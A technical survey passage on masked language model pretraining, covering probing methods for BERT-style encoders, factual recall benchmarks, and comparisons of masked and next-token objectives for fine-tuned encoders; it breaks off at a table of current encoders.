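For text, a popular explanation is that filling some gaps amounts to doing a downstream task. For example, filling the gap in "I [MASK] this movie" with "like" or "hate" amounts to judging a review. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) tested this explanation in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* by continuing BERT's training with different masks. They used word lists to find the gaps most relevant to three tasks: judging film reviews, recognising extremely partisan news and sorting news by topic. They trained one model only on those gaps, another only on the remaining gaps, and a third on random gaps.

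Training BERT further on gaps that resemble the task gave the best fine-tuned accuracy. Random masking gave results much closer to training without such gaps than to training on them, and even training without them improved on the original BERT. Gaps that resemble the task therefore help, but they don't account for most of the benefit of random masking. Because the experiment started from a fully trained BERT, it shows the effect of extra training and only suggests what happens in pretraining from scratch.

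Zhang and Hashimoto propose that the network learns from the other gaps which words depend on each other. "Goal" and "referee" often occur together because both appear in reports about football. If the rest of the text reveals the topic, knowing one of these words adds little to a prediction of the other. "New" and "York" remain strongly dependent even then. Conditional mutual information measures this remaining dependence as the average amount that one word reveals about another once all the other words are known. They prove that the error in a masked model's estimate of this quantity is at most the difference between the model's loss and the minimum possible loss, provided the estimate averages over words drawn from the true distribution.

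They then checked whether these dependencies resemble grammar. For each of 389 English sentences of up to ten words, they joined the words into a tree along the strongest dependencies in BERT and compared it with a tree drawn by linguists. In BERT's trees, 58.7% of the links were correct, compared with 54.1% for joining each word to its neighbour and 33.9% for a measure that ignores the rest of the sentence. A 2004 parser that learns without example trees scored 55.9%.

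*Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) found a weaker connection. It tested several language models on 1,700 English sentences of all lengths, and the best got 48% of the links right, against 49% for joining neighbouring words. Its measure uses only the words in the sentence, while Zhang and Hashimoto average over alternatives. Without the averaging, Zhang and Hashimoto's score also fell below that of joining neighbours, to 52.4%. Hoover and colleagues also cite the 2004 parser's original score of 63.7% on short sentences, although that parser had the advantage of being given each word's part of speech. Masked training captures dependence between words, but only part of it is grammatical.

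### The effect of fresh masks

Many of these experiments cannot separate the explanations, because several of them predict the same result. Medina Moreira and colleagues tested a more specific prediction of their linear model, which concerns the number of different masks for each example. A program can draw $K$ masks per example and reuse them throughout training, or draw a fresh mask every time. For weak signals, the model predicts that fixed masks multiply the number of examples needed to detect the shared feature by

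$$1 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)} - 1\right)$$

compared with fresh masks. At a ratio of 75%, one mask per example requires 2.7 times as many examples, and ten masks require 1.17 times as many. The formula comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not a rigorous proof, but simulations agreed with the broader calculations behind it.

Real networks showed the same pattern. Fresh masks improved accuracy for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, as long as the images were not randomly cropped or flipped. With cropping and flipping, a fixed mask covers different content each time, and most of the advantage disappeared for the transformer, although that comparison had only one run per setting.

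A small BERT trained without cropping or any equivalent averaged 62.7 on eight language tasks with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten, and 66.4 with a new mask each time a text was used. Ten masks brought most of the gain, which may explain why RoBERTa's developers found only a modest improvement when they compared new masks with a set of ten. Drawing new masks takes almost no computation and is likely to matter most for data such as heart-rate records, where few other alterations are safe.

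## Testing what text encoders have learned

Researchers usually test what a trained encoder has learned about language with a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen encoder's vectors as input and is trained to predict linguistic labels such as "noun" and "verb". If the probe then labels the words of new sentences correctly, the vectors must contain enough information to work out the parts of speech.

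### How a probe can mislead

A probe may rely only on the identity of each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". A probe that can identify the word can learn from the training labels to output "verb", even if the encoder represents nothing about grammar. A more powerful probe can memorise more of these word-label pairs.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. They trained the same kind of probe on these random labels, which it can learn only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018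 encoder that uses recurrent layers instead of attention.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity is mostly used for memorising. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduces performance on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

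Word identity also distorts comparisons between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer because it is closer to the input. Measured by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points better than an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, which scored 96.3%.

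One weakness of selectivity is that it depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the labels. The method scored 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same layer, since a deeper layer can gain selectivity just by retaining less information about which word it represents.

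Other properties need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes for a property that varies with position in a chain of reasoning, so its control gives random labels to positions instead of words. For probes that predict numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains ten control probes on shuffled targets and reports

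$$1 - \frac{\text{probe's error}}{\text{average error of the control probes}}$$

If a probe for the locations of cities is off by 300 km on average and the control probes are off by 1,200 km, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than its controls.

### Whether the encoder uses the information

Even a selective probe shows only that the encoder's vectors contain the information, which the encoder may never use to predict masked words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing a property from BERT's final vectors and checking whether BERT could still predict masked words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random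 directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of the masked words correctly.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1% | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
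| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 11.4% | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A probe easily detects where a phrase starts, but removing that information lowers BERT's accuracy at predicting words by less than a point. Removing part-of-speech information lowers it by 24 points. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what BERT uses to predict a word. The phrase result applies only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end.

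The result for grammatical relations shows a flaw in the method. The method deleted 820 directions, some of them overlapping, from vectors with only 768 dimensions, so little information of any kind remained. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated some of the tests with methods that remove less. For each class, mean projection subtracts the average vector of all other words from the average vector of the class and deletes only the resulting direction, so it deletes 41 directions for 41 grammatical relations.

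Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report results for words that BERT could see, which it reproduced 94.1% of the time. When they used mean projection to remove information about grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after random removal. When they removed information about 45 fine-grained parts of speech, it fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after random removal. Accuracy rose to about 97% when they supplied the correct labels again. With the original method, random removal had harmed performance more than targeted removal for both properties, so the new tests give better evidence that BERT uses this information. The researchers did not repeat the tests on phrases and names.

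According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Lasri and colleagues showed in 2022 that BERT also relies on a linear code for grammatical number (singular or plural) when it makes verbs agree with their subjects.

### Syntax trees in the distances between words

A probe can also look for the structure of a whole sentence. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence.

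Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between an encoder's vectors match these counts. Their probe is a single matrix $B$, which defines a squared distance between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training chooses $B$ to bring this as close as possible to $d_T(w_i,w_j)$, the number of links between the words in the tree, over all pairs of words in each sentence $s$:

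$$\min_B \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence.

Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras's theorem. If $B$ turned every link into a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others, the squared distance from "store" to "was" would be 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the number of links between them. The ordinary distance would be 2.

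For a new sentence, a program computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. On newspaper text, 82.5% of the links were correct for layer 15 of BERT-large, and 77.0% for ELMo's first layer. For comparison, linking each word to the next one got 48.9% right, and the probe got 59.8% on an untrained recurrent network. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 output dimensions, so the tree takes up a small part of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions. A similar probe, trained to make a vector's length match its word's depth in the tree, found the top word in 90.1% of sentences at layer 16 of BERT-large.

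Hewitt and Manning deliberately kept their probe weak. A deep network would parse more accurately, but its success would reveal less about the vectors. Their untrained baseline is less convincing because its design differs from BERT's. An untrained BERT would have shown more directly how much pretraining adds. Finding $B$ also requires thousands of sentences with trees drawn by linguists. Hoover and colleagues built trees from the models' own predictions, without such examples, and these trees were no more accurate than ones that simply link neighbouring words.

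*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) later compared syntax probes with targeted tests of grammar across many models and found that the probe results did not explain the models' scores on the tests. An encoder from which a probe recovers more accurate syntax trees is not necessarily better at choosing the grammatical word.

### The order in which layers resolve a sentence

Traditional language software analysed text in stages, starting with parts of speech and ending with meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar order in BERT's layers. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks on a frozen 24-layer model, BERT-large. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from the encoder.

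They measured the order in two ways. In one, a probe learns how much weight to give each layer, and the average layer under those weights is the result. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

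Suppose a probe scores 80 on the input vectors alone. Layer 1 raises the score to 86, layer 2 to 88 and layer 10 to 90, and no other layer helps. The expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 10 × 2) / 10 = 3.

By both measures, parts of speech came in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network. BERT-base showed the same general order.

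The order holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers classify "toronto" as a place. After later layers identify it as the thing being "smoked", the classification changes to an organisation, the sports team, so information about meaning corrects a simpler decision.

The expected layer also depends on how many easy examples a dataset contains. If the dataset above had fewer, so that layer 1 added 2 points instead of 6, the expected layer would rise from 3 to 4.3 without any change in BERT. Part of the order may therefore reflect how often a shallow clue is enough for each task. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) calls the pipeline claim "heavily contested", mainly because a probe may have learned the property during its own training.

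### Recalling facts through gaps

Researchers can test a model's knowledge by having it fill in a blank, without training a probe. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences such as "Dante was born in [MASK]" and checked whether the model's top choice was correct. Their test, LAMA, uses only single-token answers, and each model chooses from the same set of about 21,000 tokens. The table covers LAMA's largest part, which draws on 41 kinds of fact from Wikidata.

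| Kind of fact | Facts | Always giving the most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per subject, one subject per answer (capitals) | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many subjects share an answer | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many subjects, each with several answers | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

BERT-large nearly matched the 33.8% score of a system built to extract facts from text, even though that system was given sentences stating the facts and extra help in matching names. But for facts with several answers, BERT-large scored only 2.3 percentage points higher than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

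Test results depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better phrasings. They concluded that any single phrasing gives only a lower bound on what a model has learned.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that rephrasing a prompt can raise BERT's score on the LAMA benchmark without retrieving more knowledge. When the task was to name where someone worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second prompt asks for the wrong fact, but it makes BERT favour cities that happen to be common answers in LAMA.

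Another test used the same 41 kinds of fact but made every answer equally common. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers for each kind of fact still made up 52% of its predictions, though the five most common true answers covered only 8% of the questions. The predictions often had a similar distribution when the subject was masked as well, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". The even spread of answers also gives more weight to rare ones, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from facts that seldom appeared in BERT's training text.

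Some of the remaining answers are guesses based on names. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT-base scored 32.5% on LAMA but 23.3% on a version without easily guessed facts. BERT does store some facts, most clearly capitals, but the original scores overstate how many.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested how much of BERT's success depends on word order. They pretrained RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word kept its place. "My dog is very hairy" might become "is hairy my dog very". They pretrained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes all information about which words occur together. They then fine-tuned the models on normal text.

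In the table, the first four tasks use fine-tuning. The agreement tests use the pretrained model's own predictions, and the last row uses a probe on the frozen encoder.

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| Is a film review favourable? (SST-2) | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
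| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.5% | 89.1% | 66.9% | 62.2% |
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5% | 89.7% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Verb agreement, sentences from Wikipedia | 91.2% | 59.0% | 65.4% | – |
| Verb agreement, constructed sentences | 88.1% | 70.7% | 50.1% | – |
| Has someone swapped two neighbouring words? | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% | – |

Shuffling the words in the pretraining text lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across the fine-tuning tasks scored by accuracy. Even on PAWS, which was designed to require word order, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. One reason the drops were small is that many of these tasks depend little on word order. A network with no pretraining reaches 82% on film reviews after fine-tuning, presumably because words such as "dull" are enough to identify a negative review. The other reason is that models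 can learn word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks.

The agreement tests mask the verb in a sentence like "the dogs near the gate [MASK] hungry" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Without word order, a model cannot tell whether "dogs" or "gate" is the subject. On the Wikipedia sentences, the shuffled model did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A third agreement test, with nonsensical sentences, found no difference, but its results varied widely between training runs.

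Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked language models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together. That is a fair reading of the fine-tuned scores, but it does not show that the objective fails to teach word order, since a model trained with the same objective on normal text scored 32 points higher on agreement. A high GLUE score is weak evidence that an encoder has learned syntax.

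The experiment also showed that parsing probes can score well even on a model trained without real sentences. On newspaper text, a neural-network probe for grammatical links scored 87.0% on the normal model and 80.1% on the model trained on random words. Most of the probe's accuracy must come from its own training on parsed sentences and from word identity. This probe is more powerful than Hewitt and Manning's matrix, so their result may be less inflated.

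### Newer models

Probing research has been slow to move beyond BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 147 studies that probe for syntax, 56 of which report where in the network syntax is easiest to read. But *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* notes that work on the role of each layer has rarely gone beyond BERT. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), which trains a linear probe on every layer to study an Italian construction, also uses models from the BERT family. It is therefore uncertain how far the older findings apply to newer encoders such as ModernBERT, EuroBERT and the Ettin family.

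The rough order in which linguistic features appear across layers does not seem to depend on masking. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, earlier work on both BERT and the next-token model GPT-2 found word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top. These two models also differ in their training data, so a cleaner comparison would probe masked and next-token models trained on the same text, such as those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

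Other work also supports the advice to look below the last layer. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) cites several studies in which information about meaning was strongest before the last layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran more than 54,000 probe evaluations on the next-token models Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3, and the last layer's usual output was never the best place to probe. A good fixed choice was the output of a normalisation step inside the layer 60% of the way through the network. The usual output at that depth gave smaller and less consistent gains. Hewitt and Manning's best layers for syntax, 15 and 16 of 24, are at nearly the same relative depth.

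### Negation, numbers and rare facts

The evidence is strongest that masked encoders represent parts of speech, grammatical relations and number agreement well, because probes can recover these properties and BERT's predictions get worse when they are removed. Negation is a clear weakness. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT-large completes both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly". For facts in the LAMA benchmark where many subjects share the same answer, adding "not" left the model's top answer unchanged 45% of the time.

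Putting a misleading word before a question can also change BERT's answer. BERT-large completes "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" with "talk". When plausible wrong answers were put before questions from the same group of facts that BERT had answered correctly, it got 40% of them right. Kassner and Schütze take this as a sign that BERT matches similar contexts more than it recalls facts.

They also trained a BERT from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated. It completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly but only 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. Choosing between two labels is easier than filling a gap, but the result shows that the network can handle negation when it is trained on labels that depend on it. Someone who needs an encoder to handle negation, for example in medical notes, should fine-tune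 it on examples that include negation and test its accuracy on negated sentences separately.

The evidence on numbers is weaker. On LAMA's 1,825 questions about dates of birth, BERT-large scored 1.4%, below the 1.9% for always giving the most common answer. This does not prove a general weakness with numbers, because most people's birth dates are also rare facts, and rarity affects recall. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT recalls a fact more often when the answer appears more often in its training text, but found no such effect for how often the subject appears.

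### Running a fair probe

Before training a probe, it helps to list the ways it could get the right answer without using the property being tested. For a property of words, the main shortcut is word identity, because the probe can memorise each word's label. The test set should therefore include words that never occur in the probe's training data. If position or sentence length could reveal the answer, the control labels should depend on that instead of on word identity.

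Researchers should compare the probe's score with at least two baselines, the encoder's input vectors, which carry no context, and an untrained network of the same design. A linear probe is the best first choice. If it fails and a hidden layer seems necessary, 10 to 50 units are often enough, and researchers should report the probe's selectivity with the result. When comparing two encoders, they should use the layer from each that performs best on validation data, because layer 8 of one may not correspond to layer 8 of the other.

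Researchers need a removal test to support a claim that the encoder uses a property. Mean projection is a simple way to remove the property, and it deletes few directions. The researcher should check that a new probe can no longer find the property, that removing random directions harms performance less, and that supplying the correct labels restores performance. Agreement tests are a useful addition because they don't require training a probe, but they need the output layer from pretraining, which many users discard.

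Tests of factual recall need several phrasings of each question and roughly equal numbers of each answer. Researchers can also rerun each question with the subject masked, which takes little computation. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably came from the phrasing.

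## Using text encoders on downstream tasks, and how they compare with next-token models

Most people who use a text encoder add a small head and fine-tune the two together, rather than probing the encoder. The task determines which of the encoder's vectors the head receives and which loss to train with.

### Heads and losses for four kinds of task

Classifying a whole text requires a single vector for it. This can be the class token's vector, as in BERT, or the average of all the tokens' vectors, which is called mean pooling. A linear layer turns that vector into a score for each class, and the loss is the cross-entropy with the correct class. For two classes and BERT-base's vectors of 768 numbers, this layer has 1,538 parameters, compared with 110 million in the encoder.

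In token labelling, such as marking the names of people and places, the linear layer scores each token's vector separately, without pooling. The loss is the average cross-entropy over the tokens.

When the answer to a question is a phrase in a passage, the encoder takes the question and the passage together as input. The head gives each token one score for being the first token of the answer and another for being the last. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the true start and end.

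For retrieval, the encoder computes one pooled vector for the query and one for each passage. It processes them separately, so a search engine can encode its passages once and store the vectors. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is contrastive. It treats the passages that belong to other queries in the batch as wrong answers:

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,d_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s(q_i,d_j)/\tau}}$$

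Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two vectors, $d_i$ is the right passage for query $q_i$, $B$ is the batch size and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. If the right passage has a similarity of 0.8 and two others have 0.6 and 0.2, then at a temperature of 0.1 the right passage gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

Large batches supply more wrong passages to train against. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained first on loosely matched pairs in batches of 4,096, then in batches of 512 with hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but are not.

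### How fine-tuning fails

Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores, because the seed sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. A high learning rate can damage what the encoder learned in pretraining, and a low one can leave the new task only partly learned.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used six learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0005, and five seeds. They chose the learning rate on validation data and reported the average over seeds. One of their masked encoders, with 610 million parameters, scored 91.4 ± 0.6 on film reviews and 39.9 ± 5.3 on ReCoRD, a hard question-answering dataset (95% confidence intervals).

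An interval of that width implies a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 4 to 6 points. If it is 5 points, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a 3-point lead on ReCoRD could easily be due to chance. Reporting the best seed instead of the average makes the comparison less reliable, because it favors the model whose scores vary more.

The average can also hide runs that failed completely, so it helps to know what a model scores when it ignores its input. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and a model that always answers "none" scores 50.07. A masked encoder that had barely begun pretraining scored the same 50.07, with an interval of ±0.00. A low spread between seeds is therefore reassuring only if the score is well above that baseline.

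### Masked and next-token pretraining on the same data

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared masking ratios as part of a larger study of whether masked prediction is still the best way to pretrain an encoder. The study covers more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs and 38 models, some of which were trained further after their first 100 billion tokens. All models of a given size had the same design and were trained on the same text in the same order. During fine-tuning, the next-token models also used attention in both directions.

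The table compares the two objectives, with 40% of tokens masked for the masked models.

| Task | Masked, 210M | Next-token, 210M | Masked, 610M | Next-token, 610M | Masked, 1B | Next-token, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Token labelling | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
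| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Masked prediction is clearly better for classification and question answering. The question-answering averages exaggerate the difference, though, because ReCoRD accounts for almost two thirds of the gap at 610 million parameters. The next-token model scored 0.4 on ReCoRD, which means it failed to learn the task at all. The gap on the original SQuAD was 8 points. A next-token model has at most 1,000 fine-tuning steps to learn to use the words to its right, which may be too few for a hard task.

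Masked and next-token prediction perform about equally well on token labelling. The next-token model leads at 610 million parameters, but the lead disappears if the masked model is trained with 20% of tokens masked instead of 40%. In retrieval, the largest models differ mainly on long documents (60.5 against 56.5) and score within a point of each other on the other two datasets.

Next-token prediction learned faster at first. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 65.2 on retrieval and the masked one scored 54.5. The masked model overtook it by step 10,000 on classification and by step 20,000 on retrieval. Next-token prediction probably led early because it learns from nearly every token.

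The next-token models were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning, so they take less work to tune. On tasks such as ReCoRD, however, their scores varied little because they were poor at every learning rate.

### Next-token prediction first, masked prediction second

If models learn faster early on with next-token prediction but eventually score higher with masked prediction, using the two in that order might help. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split a fixed total of 42,000 training steps between the two objectives. They also trained finished models of both kinds for another 22,000 steps with masked prediction. The table shows the results for models with 610 million parameters.

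| Training | Classification | Token labelling | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 masked steps | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 next-token, then 32,000 masked | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000 next-token, then 21,000 masked | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000 next-token, then 10,000 masked | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000 next-token steps | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
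| Finished masked model, 22,000 more masked steps | 87.5 | 92.1 | 67.7 | 80.5 |
| Finished next-token model, 22,000 masked steps | 88.4 | 92.7 | 66.6 | 80.7 |

Using about a quarter of the training budget for next-token prediction beat masked prediction alone on every task, even against the best of the four masking ratios for each task. When the budget was split evenly, question answering scores dropped, mainly because of ReCoRD, where that model's score had an interval of ±11 points.

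Converting a finished next-token model with masked training gave better results than continuing to train a finished masked model on three of the four tasks, and was a point worse on question answering. Conversion is therefore worth considering when a finished next-token model is already available. The scores don't show that finishing next-token training first is a better use of a fixed budget, because these two models had 50% more training than the others. Conversion also takes time, as the converted model scored only 47.9 on question answering after 2,000 masked steps.

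Some developers already use the two-stage recipe. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder trained from scratch this way, whereas earlier Turkish encoders used masked prediction throughout.

### A detour through next-token prediction

Next-token prediction can also help adapt an existing encoder to a specialised field. Developers usually continue masked prediction on text from that field. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) instead used next-token prediction for most of this extra training, then returned to masked prediction.

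One study started from ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, and trained them further on biomedical text. The smaller French model trained on 10 billion tokens with next-token prediction, then on 1 billion with masked prediction, with 15% of tokens masked. The baseline trained on the same text in the same two phases, but its first phase used masked prediction with 30% of tokens masked.

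The detour raised the average score on eight French tasks from 58.9 to 61.6 for the smaller model and from 63.0 to 64.2 for the larger one, using nine fine-tuning seeds per task. The gains on eleven English tasks were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English model had less to learn because it had already read biomedical text in its original pretraining. The experiment can't confirm this because the French and English comparisons differ in both language and earlier exposure.

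They attribute the benefit to lasting changes in the lower layers. The two objectives changed the first eight layers differently, and the difference was 5 to 44 times as large as that between two masked runs with different seeds. This difference remained after training returned to masked prediction.

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested whether these changes matter by freezing some layers of the smaller French model during the detour. The average fell to 59.3, close to the baseline, with the first eight of 22 layers frozen, but stayed at 61.2 with the next seven frozen, so the gain depends on training the lower layers. However, they did not freeze the same layers in the masked baseline, so adapting to a new field may require training those layers whichever objective is used. Copying the changed lower layers into the baseline model didn't transfer the benefit.

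### Ettin's paired models

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared the objectives with much more data. Its Ettin suite pairs masked encoders with next-token models of the same shape, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The two models in each pair differ only in their objective and the direction of their attention.

Weller and colleagues found that their encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on MNLI, while their next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. The encoders also did better on retrieval, but the next-token models were better at generating text. Weller and colleagues thus agree with Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues that masked prediction gives better encoders for classification and retrieval when model size and data are equal.

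The two groups disagree about how well next-token models can be converted into encoders. Weller and colleagues trained their next-token models on another 50 billion tokens with a masked objective, but the converted models still fell short of the original encoders. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 41.4 on retrieval, against 42.2 for the encoder. Conversion hardly helped on MNLI. They attribute the other study's success to its small training budget, because next-token prediction still benefits from its faster start at that scale.

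The two studies used almost the same amount of conversion training, since the earlier study's 22,000 steps come to about 52 billion tokens. But that training was half as long as the original pretraining in the earlier study, and only 2.5% as long in Ettin. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted a model using 5% of its original training budget, it also trailed the masked model on classification and retrieval. Both sets of results fit the view that conversion must be long relative to the original pretraining, though neither group varied that ratio at Ettin's scale.

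### Separating the objective from size and data

Models adapted from next-token training lead the rankings of embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search or comparison. This is odd if masked prediction makes better encoders. Okada and colleagues tested two possible causes separately, the training objective and the amount of pretraining data. They pretrained an encoder and a next-token model on the same 10 or 20 billion tokens, and added a third model that had already been pretrained on next-token prediction with about 10 trillion tokens. They then gave all three the same two rounds of contrastive training, with attention in both directions. The scores below are averages over five kinds of embedding task.

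| Language and size | Masked, same data | Next-token, same data | Next-token, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |
| English, 0.5B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1B | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |

With the same data, the encoder led by 1.5 to 4.9 points. The extensively pretrained next-token model beat the one trained on little data by 4.4 to 5.7 points, enough to overtake the encoder in every row. The advantage of adapted next-token models therefore comes from their earlier training. The encoder's lead may not come entirely from its objective, because the encoder used ModernBERT's design and the next-token model used Llama's. But Okada and colleagues tried two other next-token designs, and neither beat the encoder on average.

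Adapting a model pretrained on 100 billion tokens worked about as well as adapting a different one pretrained on 18 trillion, so the amount of pretraining text is not the whole explanation either.

Masked encoders might also stop benefiting from more text. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained encoders of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens. Their fine-tuned scores levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, although the loss kept falling. Increasing model size brings diminishing returns as well. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that going from 400 million to 1 billion parameters adds only 0.8 points to Ettin's GLUE score.

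### Current encoders

Park and colleagues collected scores for the main English encoders. BEIR is a collection of retrieval tasks scored by how high relevant documents rank.

| Encoder | Parameters | GLUE | SQuAD 2.0 | BEIR |
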